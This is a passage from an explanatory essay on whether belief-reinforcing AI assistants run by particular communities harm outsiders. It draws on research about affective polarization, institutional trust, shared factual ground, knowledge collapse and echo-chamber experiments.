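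In *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (2024), a study of about 32,000 Americans, many of the treatments reduced partisan hostility and several reduced support for undemocratic practices, but different treatments worked best for each. Stories about likeable people from the other party were among the best at reducing hostility, while correcting mistaken beliefs about what opponents want was among the best at reducing support for undemocratic practices. An assistant that told members their opponents were planning to rig elections might therefore do more damage to democracy than one that only made members dislike them.

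All of these experiments took place in the United States. The political scientist Lars Erik Berntzen and colleagues surveyed about 18,000 people in nine democracies and asked a third of them to write down three things that supporters of their favourite and least favourite parties had in common. Feelings towards the least favourite party's supporters warmed by 3 to 10 points in six countries, though the American change fell just short of statistical significance. Across the nine countries together, people who did the exercise became less willing to avoid opponents or discriminate against them and more supportive of their right to stand in elections, but their approval of aggression did not change.

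The University of Bergen quotes Berntzen as concluding that "too much polarization is dangerous", but the results differed too much between countries to support such a general conclusion. The exercise hardly affected these other attitudes in the United States, and in Italy several moved in the wrong direction. People may also approve of one thing in a survey and do another when a neighbour applies for a job.

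Evidence about reducing hostility may also be a poor guide to what happens when an AI increases it. Berntzen and his colleagues asked another third of their participants to list differences between the two parties' supporters. They expected this task to increase hostility, but it didn't. Perhaps people already hear so much about these differences that a reminder has no effect. A task that takes a few minutes also can't show what happens to someone who consults a belief-reinforcing assistant every day for years.

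Whether hostility endangers democracy is still "hotly debated", according to *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?* The experiments give more support to the claim that hostility affects how people deal with one another, which is also the effect a particular outsider could most easily complain about.

### Institutions that depend on trust

Aylsworth and Castro describe harm to groups, which surveys of individual attitudes can easily miss. Some groups act together for aims that no member could achieve alone. If a bus hits Manchester United's star player, it harms the club as well as the player, because the club is less likely to win a trophy. A democratic state is also a group of this kind, and in their view it is almost always wrong to undermine its ability to govern itself. People who think that only individuals matter morally can accept much the same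 argument, because citizens have an interest in a state that works.

Aylsworth and Castro hold that people trust an institution when they rely on it to keep a commitment. The institution deserves this trust if it is competent, responds to people's reliance on it, and gives them good reason to believe both. They imagine a king whose volunteer soldiers stop turning up because of rumours that the treasury is short of money. Even if the rumours are false, the king can no longer defend his subjects, so he no longer deserves their trust. Police and courts are vulnerable in the same way because they need people to report crimes and testify. When fewer people do, more cases fail, which gives citizens a further reason for distrust.

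Aylsworth and Castro focus on social media companies that profit from holding people's attention, but a community's AI could start the same cycle. Suppose an anti-government group's assistant tells members that the county court is a fraud. Two members who saw a burglary refuse to testify, and the burglar goes free. The victim, who has never heard of the assistant, loses the protection of a working court. She has a strong claim against the witnesses because the duty to testify applies to everyone.

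Kelly's comparison of 42 countries suggests that the effect on trust could extend well beyond such cases. In countries with one standard deviation more affective polarization, trust in politicians and political institutions was 0.12 to 0.24 standard deviations lower, depending on what else he controlled for. He found no clear relationship between trust and issue polarization. The link with affective polarization was strongest among people who were less polarized themselves, perhaps because they blame the political system for how partisans behave. Distrust could also cause affective polarization, and Kelly thinks each may feed the other. He reports, though, that a survey experiment also points to an effect of polarization on trust.

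If less polarized people lose trust because of how divided they think society is, a community could lower their trust without persuading them of its beliefs. A few hundred members who insulted their opponents loudly enough might convince their neighbours that the whole town was bitterly divided. One group would probably have little effect on trust in a national parliament, but it could have a larger effect on trust in a local school board.

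Distrust isn't always a loss, however. Aylsworth and Castro point out that too much trust can lead citizens to support unjust wars. They also mention Baltimore, where years of police corruption and violence made residents reluctant to cooperate with officers. An assistant that told residents about the corruption would have lowered their trust, but the police would have been to blame. The institutional argument is therefore strongest when the distrust is undeserved, or when people act on it in ways that hurt someone like the burglary victim.

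### Divisive movements with just causes

Daniel Kreiss and Shannon McGregor (2024) object more broadly to treating polarization as bad in itself. In *A review and provocation*, they argue that research on polarization often ignores inequality and what the opposing groups want. A measure of distance or dislike can't distinguish a movement for racial equality from the white supremacists who oppose it. The campaigns against slavery and segregation were right, though they bitterly divided Americans. In a 1966 Gallup poll, 63 percent of Americans had an unfavourable opinion of Martin Luther King, and segregation would have lasted longer if the country had put harmony first.

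A defender of the harm argument can reply that such movements set back people's interests without wronging them. Slaveholders lost a great deal when slavery ended, but they never had a right to own people. Citizens also have no right to politics in which nobody raises a painful subject. Much of the hostility also came from the people who defended slavery and segregation, so it would be strange to attribute it to those who asked for equality.

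This reply makes the verdict depend on whether a community's cause is just, which is what the two sides disagree about. An anti-abortion congregation and an abortion-rights group may each see themselves as successors to the abolitionists. People can often agree more easily on how a community's members may treat particular people. King wanted protests to create enough tension to force white leaders to negotiate, but he insisted on nonviolence. Someone who thinks he was right to anger segregationists can still hold that it would have been wrong to refuse their children medical care. The same rule can apply to both groups in the abortion dispute, whichever is right.

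### Polarization without bad reasoning

People's beliefs can also diverge without anyone reasoning badly. Weatherall and O'Connor (2023), in *Fake News!*, review mathematical models in which this happens even when nobody introduces misleading content. In one type, people share their evidence but give less weight to evidence from those who disagree with them. In another, people follow the rules of probability perfectly but start with different beliefs about related matters. For example, if a drug company announces that a trial found no side effects at all, someone who trusts the company becomes more confident that the drug is safe, while someone who suspects it of hiding results becomes more worried.

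The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* (2023) that reasonable people can even predict that their opinions will diverge. In one of his examples, a word puzzle, a researcher tosses a fair coin out of the players' sight. If it lands heads, each player briefly sees some letters with gaps that can be filled to make a word, such as P_A_ET. If it lands tails, the letters each player sees can't be completed to make a word.

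Suppose players find the word half the time when there is one. Over many tosses, a quarter of the players will find a word and know that the coin landed heads. For the rest, the standard formula lowers the probability of heads from 50 to 33 percent. The average confidence in heads is then

¼ × 100 + ¾ × 33.3 = 50 percent,

so the players as a whole have not moved. Dorst's point is that finding nothing is harder to interpret than finding a word, since a player can't be sure how strongly her own failure counts against there being one. If it is reasonable for her to lower her confidence only to 40 percent, the average becomes

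¼ × 100 + ¾ × 40 = 55 percent.

A second group that sees words only when the coin lands tails will drift towards tails by the same amount. Under the usual theory of rational belief, nobody should expect their confidence to move in a particular direction, so Dorst has to justify departing from that theory.

Finding a flaw in an argument is clear evidence against it, but failing to find one is ambiguous. An assistant that helps members look for flaws only in outsiders' arguments could therefore move them steadily towards the community's view, even if every flaw it found was real.

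If so, members may not deserve blame for their opinions. Outsiders should also be careful about calling the community's sources misinformation, since Weatherall and O'Connor warn that such judgments can reflect little more than a person's own background beliefs. But the people who set the assistant to examine only one side could have foreseen the result. Good reasoning about politics also doesn't excuse mistreating people. Even a landlord who has thought carefully about immigration wrongs an applicant if he throws away her form because of her accent.

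### One group and its neighbours

Suppose a group of secular parents has an AI assistant built on the group's views about education. At first, members oppose any increase in public money for religious schools. After a year of arguments from the assistant, most want to end the funding altogether. Families at a nearby evangelical church now have neighbours who disagree with them more than before. They may find this unpleasant and may eventually lose a vote on the funding, but they have no claim to their neighbours' agreement or to winning the vote.

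Suppose the group also instructs the assistant to describe the church's families as bigots whose children are a danger to others. One member of the group runs a private nursery, where a four-year-old from the church is next on the waiting list. The member has always followed the list and taken children from the church before, but this time she gives the place to another child.

All four premises of the harm argument hold here. The girl has an interest in the place, and the nursery's past practice shows that she would otherwise have got it. Her parents joined the list on the understanding that the nursery would follow it, so she has a claim to her turn. The member is responsible for turning her away, and the group shares responsibility because it wrote the description and could have foreseen that someone would act on it.

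The case is easier to make because the girl is an identifiable person who lost a specific thing, her place at the nursery. If the nursery had taken her and the members had only become more opposed to funding her church's school, any loss would have come through a public vote.

Hostility can still fall short of harm. If members' average rating of the church families drops from 50 to 20 but members still serve the families in shops and teach their children fairly, the families suffer at most what Feinberg called offence. But some opinions are about what should happen to particular people. If the assistant persuaded members that evangelical parents should lose custody of their children, the families would have good reason to worry even if nobody disliked them, especially if one of the members was a social worker.

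## Loss of shared factual ground

Shared factual ground includes overlap in what people believe, *common knowledge*, and an agreed way of settling disputes. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Losing this ground is a different problem from polarization, though one can lead to the other. Two groups that dislike each other may still agree about how many beds the hospital has and whether the river flooded in March, while friendly neighbours may disagree about both.

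### A lake and an assistant

Suppose a town has a swimming lake, and half the residents belong to an outdoor-living group that runs its own AI assistant. In a normal summer, all the residents accept the county laboratory's weekly bacteria count. They believe the lake is clean, and they know everyone else believes it too.

One week in July the count is too high. Everybody reads the result and believes it, but the assistant has told members that other residents care only about tourism and will call the result a mistake. The other residents assume that the group distrusts laboratories. Both sides expect a fight, so nobody proposes closing the beach, although everyone would vote for it. Residents still have overlapping beliefs and an agreed test, but they have lost common knowledge, because neither side knows that the other believes the result.

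In August the lake is clean again, and everyone in the town knows that everyone else thinks so. But members now believe it because their assistant tells them so, and they have come to regard the laboratory as corrupt. The town no longer has a test that everyone accepts, and nobody will notice until the assistant and the laboratory give different answers.

Suppose instead that the group never lost its trust in the laboratory. After a storm in September, half the residents think the water is contaminated and half don't. Their beliefs about the water don't overlap, so they have no common knowledge about it either, since knowing something requires believing it. But everyone knows that everyone will accept the laboratory's count on Friday, so the argument will end then.

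A town can clear up a misunderstanding with a public meeting or end a factual disagreement with a count, but only if residents agree on what evidence would settle the question. An AI that teaches a community's members to distrust every outside authority may therefore do more damage than one that gets a few facts wrong.

### What everyone loses

The philosopher Hannah Arendt's essay *Truth and Politics* (1967) gives the best-known argument that everyone depends on shared facts. She separated factual truths, such as Germany's invasion of Belgium in August 1914, from truths that people can reach by reasoning, such as the theorems of geometry. If everyone forgot a theorem, somebody could work it out again. But events could always have gone differently, so once the witnesses and records are gone, nobody can reason their way back to what happened. Her example was Soviet history books, which left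 out Leon Trotsky's part in the Russian Revolution.

Arendt had no objection to political disagreement, but two people can draw opposite lessons from the invasion of Belgium only if both accept that it took place. She called freedom of opinion "a farce" unless people have factual information and the facts themselves are not in dispute. She also thought that people who are constantly lied to rarely come to believe the lies, and more often stop believing anything, which leaves them unable to find their bearings.

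Arendt's main concern was governments, which can rewrite schoolbooks and close archives, while a congregation can't. But she also worried about people treating facts as opinions, and a community's AI could easily encourage this. If it presents the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust as something on which the community has its own view, the fact loses standing even if no member denies it.

Shared factual ground resembles what economists call a *public good*, such as street lighting. One person can use a public good without leaving less for others, and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. A resident who never swims still benefits when the town can settle a question about the lake in a week and move on to the school budget. She loses that benefit if residents no longer agree on a test that would settle the question, even if she has never heard of the assistant.

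In *Bad Beliefs* (2021), the philosopher Neil Levy compares misleading sources to pollution. People know most of what they know because they trust others, and in his view this is usually rational even when it leads them to false beliefs. In *It's Our Epistemic Environment, Not Our Attitude Toward Truth, That Matters* (2023), he gives the example of a detective who reasons well from the evidence he has but arrests an innocent person because the real criminal planted evidence.

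People treat what others do as evidence. In *Bad Beliefs*, a reply to Levy's book of the same name, Gadsby explains that somebody who lives without apparent concern for climate change gives the people around them a small reason not to worry. In the same way, if a dozen families from the outdoor-living group let their children swim after a warning, other parents may conclude that the water is fine without anyone telling them anything false. Levy calls cleaning up an environment with such misleading evidence a collective action problem, because no individual can make much difference.

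In *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, Simpson and Handfield (2025) agree with Levy that improving people's sources works better than urging them to think critically, but they deny that it is rational to defer uncritically to the authorities of one's own group. They use an example from Levy's book, in which nineteenth-century colonial explorers rejected indigenous dietary knowledge that could have saved their lives. The explorers relied on other people for navigation and much else, but they missed this knowledge because they relied only on members of their own group.

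Responsibility for an epistemic spillover depends partly on who is right in this dispute. If Levy is right, members who trust their community's assistant may have done nothing unreasonable, and most of the responsibility lies with whoever set it up. If Simpson and Handfield are right, members share more of the responsibility, at least when they know that many people outside the group disagree with them and never look into the reasons.

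### Learning that others can use

People also add to shared knowledge without meaning to. A programmer who works out why her software crashes mainly wants it running again, but if she posts the answer on a public forum, thousands of strangers can use it. Economists call this side effect an *externality*. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of what happens when AI gives people less reason to learn this way.

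In the model, a good decision requires general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of one's own case, such as one's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is useless without general knowledge. Effort produces both, but people make that effort only to help with their own case, because each person's addition to general knowledge is negligible. An AI that gives good advice about individual cases therefore leads people to make less effort, so they add less to general knowledge. Meanwhile, parts of that knowledge go out of date as new diseases and treatments appear.

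Acemoglu and colleagues measure the stock by its precision, which rises as people's uncertainty falls. If a generation inherits precision X and adds new information N, and change in the world adds uncertainty D, the next generation inherits

1 ÷ (D + 1 ÷ (X + N)).

With the invented values X = 4, N = 1 and D = 0.05, the next generation inherits 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.2) = 4, so new learning exactly replaces what has gone out of date. If AI advice halves the new information to 0.5, the stock drops to about 3.7, and it would eventually settle near 2.9 if people kept learning at that rate. But learning is less useful when there is less general knowledge to combine it with, so people put even less effort into it.

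How far general knowledge declines depends on how strongly effort responds to its rewards. If a 1 percent fall in the reward reduces effort by less than 4 percent, general knowledge settles at a lower level but doesn't disappear. If effort responds more strongly, general knowledge can disappear when there is too little of it to begin with, and it always disappears once the AI's advice is accurate enough. Moderately accurate advice can still leave people better off in the long run, but very accurate advice leaves them worse off.

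Acemoglu and colleagues describe "islands", groups of equal size that pool general knowledge only among their own members. Fewer, larger islands always make people better off, because each person's effort benefits more people. A community that asks its own assistant everything, and drops out of public forums and Wikipedia, is a little like a group that moves to a smaller island. The people it leaves behind lose whatever its members would have contributed. If 500 average contributors leave a pool of 50,000, the pool loses 1 percent of its contributions.

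However, the model does not directly cover belief-reinforcing AI. Acemoglu and colleagues assume accurate advice and users who weigh it correctly, which rules out false belief, flattery and polarization. Every contribution in the model is also informative, so pooling can only help. If a community's contributions are mostly false, its neighbours may be better off if it doesn't share them.

The paper is purely theoretical and has not yet been peer reviewed, though it cites evidence that activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow has fallen since people began asking AI instead. Even if the loss is real, it may not be a harm, because the programmer never owed strangers her answers and the retired pharmacist never owed her neighbours free advice about medicines.

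### Nobody owes anyone agreement

A critic could extend that point to shared facts in general. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls argued that people who reason freely and in good faith will still disagree, partly because they have had different experiences. *The Problem with Disagreement on Social Media* (Edenberg, 2021) draws on Rawls to argue that citizens can accept a decision as legitimate while thinking it wrong. If so, it is hard to see what complaint an outsider has against a community whose members simply believe something else.

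This argument is convincing when people lose only the overlap between their beliefs. A geologist has no right to neighbours who accept the age of the Earth. But some people take on a duty to judge claims in a particular way. Jurors, for example, promise to decide a case on the evidence they hear in court. Suppose a community's assistant tells members that police laboratories invent their DNA results. During a burglary trial, a juror asks it about a DNA test that points to somebody other than the defendant. She then persuades the other jurors to ignore the test, and they convict the defendant.

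The defendant has lost his liberty, and we can suppose the jury would otherwise have acquitted him. He was entitled to a verdict based on the evidence. The juror is the most to blame, but the community shares responsibility if it could have foreseen that members would take such advice into the jury room. Election officials and building inspectors have similar duties. But most people, most of the time, have not promised anyone to accept a laboratory's results, so this kind of complaint covers only a small part of what Arendt feared losing.

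### How much common ground there was

Americans did not always have shared factual ground to lose. In the early nineteenth century, most of their newspapers openly served a party, and readers of rival papers often got incompatible accounts of the same events. Even when nearly everyone agreed, they could be wrong. In August 1964, Congress accepted the government's report that North Vietnamese boats had attacked American ships twice in the Gulf of Tonkin. Only two senators and no member of the House voted against the resolution that allowed President Johnson to widen the war. Historians now think the second attack never happened.

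Levy also distrusts the idea that we have entered a "post-truth" age, because the people who say so usually think they are on the side of truth. He notes that the British politician Michael Gove became a symbol of contempt for expertise because of a shortened quotation. Gove had said that people were tired of experts from organisations with acronyms who claimed to know best and kept getting things wrong. Gove was disputing those experts' record, which is an appeal to the facts.

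All this weakens the case for nostalgia more than the argument that outsiders are harmed. Outsiders are set back if they are worse off than they would have been without the community's AI, whether or not the 1960s were any better. The Gulf of Tonkin does show that agreement has little value on its own. Americans learned the truth because journalists and historians could check the records, and because people with different views of the war accepted much of what they found. Losing the ability to correct errors in this way would be worse than losing the false consensus of 1964.

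### Cheering in surveys

Much of the evidence that people disagree about facts comes from surveys, in which people don't always say what they believe. Just after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017, the political scientists Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans unlabelled photographs of his crowd and of the much larger crowd at Barack Obama's inauguration in 2009, and asked which picture contained more people. About 15 percent of Trump voters chose the picture of Trump's crowd, compared with 2 percent of Hillary Clinton's voters. Levy doubts that any of them believed their answer. Better-educated Republicans chose Trump's crowd more often than less-educated ones, probably because they recognised the photograph and saw a chance to support their side.

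If people give such answers to show support for their party, paying them to be accurate might reduce the bias. John Bullock and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, asking questions such as whether unemployment had risen under a particular president. When they paid small sums for correct answers, the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers shrank by more than half. When they also paid a smaller sum for answering "don't know", it shrank by about 80 percent.

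That is a large reduction, but not all of it reflects hidden agreement. People who accept payment for answering "don't know" have shown that they lack a belief, not that they share one with the other party. Levy adds that a reward may lead people to examine an answer they gave sincerely and find that they never really believed it.

Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar (2021) reported less encouraging results in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior*. They let people look up answers before responding and offered some of them money for correct answers. Even those offered money tended to choose sources that favoured their own side, and most of the gap between the parties' answers remained. This experiment is more relevant to belief-reinforcing AI because a community's assistant is also a source people consult for answers. If members rely on it even when a mistake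 would cost them money, they probably no longer share with outsiders a way to check what is true.

Cheering, or professing a belief to support one's side, can also do damage. If half a town claims to believe that the laboratory fakes its results, the other half may think they mean it. Both halves would then privately trust the laboratory without knowing that the other did. An experiment that pays participants for accurate answers would find that the two halves' beliefs almost fully overlap, but it would miss the loss of common knowledge.

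### Respect before facts

Edenberg argues, against the rest of the debate, that political division is at root a moral breakdown, and that trying to repair it with better information may make it worse. Two citizens might discuss vaccines, each willing to learn from the other. If one keeps dismissing good evidence, the other has a reason to think less of that person's judgment, so they may part with less respect than they began with. Respect for someone's reliability depends on their record. Edenberg would build instead on the respect people owe each other simply as persons, which no one forfeits by arguing badly.

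She also notes that people now dispute the standards for evidence and expertise as often as they dispute particular claims. That observation fits the loss of an agreed test better than it fits a purely moral diagnosis. Residents of the lakeside town could consider each other decent and still be unable to decide whether to close the beach, because half trust the assistant and half trust the laboratory.

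Respect could still help the two halves agree on a new test. For example, each half might name a laboratory and promise in advance to accept any result on which both laboratories agree. People rarely make such an arrangement with neighbours they consider stupid or evil. If Edenberg is even partly right, an assistant that gets every fact about the lake right but regularly describes outsiders as dupes could do more to destroy shared ground than one that gets the facts wrong but describes outsiders politely.

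### One model for everyone

The safest way to secure overlap in belief might seem to be for everyone to consult the same AI. But then everyone would also make the same mistakes. Suppose three sources answer yes-or-no questions, each is wrong 10 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority of them is wrong only when at least two err together:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

Suppose a person checks yes-or-no questions against three independent sources, each wrong 10 percent of the time. Someone who goes with the majority is wrong 2.8 percent of the time, while someone who relies on a single source is wrong 10 percent of the time. If everyone in a country relies on the same single source, they all make the same errors, so nobody is left to notice them.

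Using several general chatbots may not help much. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that different language models often give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions, and they worry that long exposure could make people's thinking more uniform. Peterson (2025), in *AI and the problem of knowledge collapse*, argues that language models tend to produce views from the centre of their training data, so wide reliance on them could push less common ideas out of circulation. In the example of the three sources, if all three repeat one answer half the time, the majority is wrong 6.4 percent of the time, and half the benefit of using three sources is lost.

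Communities have a serious argument for running their own AI. A Catholic assistant and a vegan one may cover questions that get too little attention in the big companies' models, and models that learn from their own users' feedback may come to differ even more. If so, outsiders could benefit from these communities.

Comparing several sources reduces error only under conditions that belief-reinforcing AI often fails to meet. First, people have to compare the answers. If three sources are each wrong 10 percent of the time and each person consults only one, everyone is still wrong 10 percent of the time. Second, each source must be right more often than not. If three communities' assistants are each wrong 60 percent of the time on a question, perhaps because the communities inherited the same folklore, and their errors are otherwise independent, the majority answer is wrong 64.8 percent of the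 time, which is worse than asking one assistant.

### Diversity that helps a group learn

Simulations of scientific communities show more precisely when variety is useful. *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2025) models 100 researchers who each make 20 yes-or-no choices about methods and assumptions. How well one choice works depends on five of the others, so a researcher can get stuck with a combination that no single change improves. Researchers can change one choice at random, copy a more successful contact, or ask an AI for advice on four choices at once.

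In one version, everyone used the same AI, which passed on part of a solution from one of the ten most successful researchers. The group improved quickly at first, but its members converged sooner than researchers without AI and settled on a poorer solution. In another version, a personalised AI tried all 16 combinations of the four choices for each researcher and recommended the best. This worked well when researchers used it rarely, but when they used it often, they stopped exploring and also settled early. Under heavy use, the most successful group was one in which only half the researchers had the personalised AI.

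Here, "personalised" means that the AI looks for a change that would improve a researcher's work, and the researcher can tell whether the change worked. A belief-reinforcing AI would more often recommend the combination the researcher already had. It would preserve differences between communities, but without the search for improvements that made those differences useful. The mixed group also depended on members copying one another's successes, which they couldn't have done if half of them had learned to distrust the other half.

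The philosopher Kevin Zollman reached a similar conclusion in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), using the history of stomach ulcers. Some early researchers suspected that bacteria caused ulcers. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in the stomach, and most of the field turned to acid as the explanation. In the early 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found the bacterium that causes most ulcers. Zollman thinks the 1954 result persuaded too many people too quickly.

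In Zollman's simulations, scientists choose between two treatments and learn from their own results and those of their contacts. If everyone sees everyone's results, a run of bad luck can lead them all to abandon the better treatment. Either limited contact or stubborn initial beliefs can prevent this by keeping some scientists testing it for longer. But when Zollman combined limited contact with stubborn beliefs, scientists held on to the worse treatment for too long. The diversity of beliefs has to be transient, lasting until the evidence is good enough and then ending.

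A belief-reinforcing AI strengthens a community's convictions and may steer members away from outsiders' results. If a natural-health group had insisted throughout the 1960s that bacteria cause ulcers, it would have been right, but that alone would not have helped anyone outside the group. Marshall and Warren eventually persuaded skeptical doctors by publishing evidence that others could check. Marshall also drank a culture of the bacterium and developed an inflamed stomach. To help outsiders, the group would have needed to test its belief in a way that doctors also accepted.

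## How large the effects of echo chambers and filter bubbles have been

A community can learn from outsiders' evidence only if its members see that evidence and trust it. Researchers worried about closed information environments long before any community had a chatbot. Some recorded what people read, to find out how many live in such an environment, and others changed people's news or social media feeds to see whether their views changed too. Nearly all of these studies measured the people who used the media, so they are only indirect evidence about outsiders. They are still relevant because a source that barely changes its users' views can have little effect on outsiders through those users.

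### How many people live in one

Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016) examined the browsing histories of 50,000 Americans who regularly read news online in *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*. They scored each outlet by the conservative share of its audience, with the BBC and the New York Times towards the left and Fox News and Newsmax towards the right. They measured segregation as the average difference between the scores of the outlets that two randomly chosen people visited (Messy Matters, *Popping the Filter Bubble*). If one person's outlets had audiences that were 40 percent conservative and the other's 55 percent, the pair would differ by 15 points.

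Flaxman and colleagues found that the news people read was more politically divided when they reached it through social networks and search engines than when they went straight to a news site, as the idea of a filter bubble predicts. But people also saw more from the side they liked less through these channels. This can happen because someone who opens only the home page of one mainstream paper reads a narrow but moderate range of news, while a social feed may mix partisan outlets from the reader's own side with a few from the other. Flaxman and colleagues judged the overall effect to be modest because most reading consisted of direct visits to mainstream home pages.

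Andrew Guess found much the same in *(Almost) Everything in Moderation* (2021), which used records of Americans' browsing in 2015 and 2016. Most people in both parties had fairly moderate media diets, but a small group of committed partisans produced a disproportionate share of the traffic to slanted sites. PoliSciData reports that the parties' diets overlapped by 65 percent in 2015 and by about 50 percent in 2016, an election year. At 100 percent, Democrats' and Republicans' diets would be spread across the political range in the same way.

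*How Many People Live in Politically Partisan Online News Echo Chambers* (Fletcher, Robertson and Nielsen, 2021) used surveys from seven countries to estimate how many people got all their online news from outlets whose audiences leaned roughly the same way. About 5 percent of internet news users did, and in every country more people read no online news at all. RDI, an American pro-democracy group, puts the figure for the United States closer to 10 percent. A 2022 literature review by the Reuters Institute, also published by the Royal Society, puts it at 6 to 8 percent of the British public. The review concludes that echo chambers are much less widespread than people commonly assume, and it found no support for the filter bubble hypothesis.

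Partisan echo chambers have been more common on television than online in the United States. Daniel Muise, Duncan Watts and colleagues analysed billions of browsing and viewing records from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that 17 percent of Americans were in a partisan audience through television, compared with about 4 percent online. Television viewers were also several times more likely to keep the same partisan news diet from one month to the next.

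Facebook looks less open than the web as a whole. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used data on every active adult user in the United States in 2020. The median user got 50.4 percent of what they saw from friends, pages and groups on their own political side and 14.7 percent from the other side. For 20.6 percent of users, or about 48 million of the 231 million monthly users, the like-minded share was above three quarters. But like-minded sources also post about things other than politics, such as their holidays, and political posts made up only about 7 percent of what the median user saw.

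### Why the estimates disagree

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 129 studies in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (2024) and traced much of the disagreement between their results to method. Studies of who connects with whom often find echo chambers, while studies of everything people read and watch tend not to.

Suppose a woman follows 50 accounts on X, and 45 of them belong to members of her church. A study of who follows whom would find that 90 percent of her connections are like-minded. But she spends ten minutes a day on X and an hour with a regional newspaper and the evening news. If she spends nine of the ten minutes on posts by church members, she gets nine of her seventy minutes, or 13 percent, from like-minded sources. Both figures are correct, but the first is more useful for estimating how quickly a rumour could reach her from the congregation, and the second for estimating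 whether she will also hear somebody contradict it.

Studies of people's whole news diets can also miss segregation, because a Democrat and a Republican may read different articles in the same newspaper. Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues (2023) found that audiences for political news on Facebook were more segregated by individual story than by outlet. Counting visits can understate segregation as well, because it ignores how long people stay. Garimella, Smith and colleagues (2021) timed the visits of tens of thousands of web users and found that people stayed longer on news sites that matched their own politics.

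Nguyen distinguishes echo chambers from epistemic bubbles by trust, which none of these methods measures. Someone who reads the New York Times every morning to collect examples of its dishonesty has a balanced browsing history but may still be in an echo chamber. The 5 percent figure is therefore closer to a count of people in epistemic bubbles. It is also an average over whole countries. Members of a community that has built its own AI may be much more closed off than that average, or no more closed off than anyone else if they mainly use the AI to plan sermons or recipes.

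### What happened when researchers changed people's news

In early 2018 the economist Ro'ee Levy recruited Americans through Facebook advertisements. He offered some of them Facebook subscriptions to up to four liberal news outlets, and others subscriptions to up to four conservative ones. About two months later, 17,635 people answered a second survey. People offered outlets from the other side were only about 0.03 standard deviations less hostile to the opposing party than people offered outlets from their own side. Their political opinions didn't detectably change. The effect may have been small partly because Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show people posts from opposing outlets, even after they had subscribed.

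The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, in a collaboration between academics and Meta, which owns both. For three months, Nyhan and colleagues moved posts from like-minded sources down the feeds of some of their 23,377 participants, which cut those posts from 53.7 to 36.2 percent of what these people saw. The researchers measured eight attitudes, including affective polarization, extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimated effects were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of the eight. People in the treated group were more likely than those in the control group to react to the like-minded posts they did see.

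In a second experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithm's choice of posts with a *chronological feed*, which shows the newest first. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. The chronological feed reduced the time people spent on the platforms but did not detectably change their polarization or political attitudes. In a third experiment, the researchers removed reshared posts from people's feeds. This reduced how much political news they saw but had no detectable effect on their opinions.

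Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) tested a bigger change than rearranging a feed by paying people to deactivate their Facebook accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. An index of the participants' political polarization fell by 0.16 standard deviations. Most of the change was in their views on policy, and the researchers found no significant effect on dislike of the other party. People who left Facebook also knew less about the news, so leaving may not have made them better citizens. A larger version of the experiment before the 2020 election found little effect on polarization.

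David Broockman and Joshua Kalla (2022) made the largest change to anyone's news consumption. They recruited 763 regular Fox News viewers and paid a random group of them $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week during September 2020. These people became 5 percentage points more likely to believe that COVID-19 can have lasting effects, 10 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden's supporters were happy when police officers got shot, and 13 points less likely to expect that many more officers would be shot if Biden won. When the payments stopped, they went back to Fox, and most of the effects had faded two months later.

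The second and third of those beliefs are about political opponents and what they would bring about. Outsiders have more reason to care about these beliefs than about a viewer's position on taxes, because someone who thinks his neighbour celebrates murder may treat her accordingly. But the experiment did not track how viewers treated other people.

Liu and colleagues (2025) found that slanted video recommendations had no consistent effect on people's policy views. They ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site they built to look like YouTube, using real videos about subjects such as gun control and the minimum wage. Some people saw balanced recommendations, while others saw recommendations that leaned one way or became steadily more extreme. However, the viewing sessions were short, and the researchers point out that experiments of this size can't detect very small effects.

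### Two experiments on X

The clearest effect on hostility comes from *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025). The researchers built a browser extension that reordered people's feeds on X as the page loaded, without the company's involvement. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and biased treatment of facts, and the extension moved posts that had at least four of them.

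The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the extension left the feeds alone for the first three. In one trial, with 727 people, the extension pushed such posts far down the feed, and participants were 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group on the 100-degree feeling thermometer. In the other trial, with 529 people, it inserted extra posts of this kind that agreed with the participant's politics, and participants were 2.48 degrees colder than the control group. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the rise in hostility among Americans. The true effects could be much smaller or nearly twice as large, since the 95 percent confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees and from 0.17 to 4.79.

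The two trials changed the number of hostile posts by very different amounts. An average participant saw 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile. One trial removed 91 percent of the hostile posts, or about 15 a day, while the other increased them by 23 percent, or about 4 a day. If these rough figures are right, adding 4 hostile posts had as large an effect as removing 15. The margins of error are wide enough that this could be chance, but people who already see plenty of hostility could plausibly barely notice its absence and still react to more.

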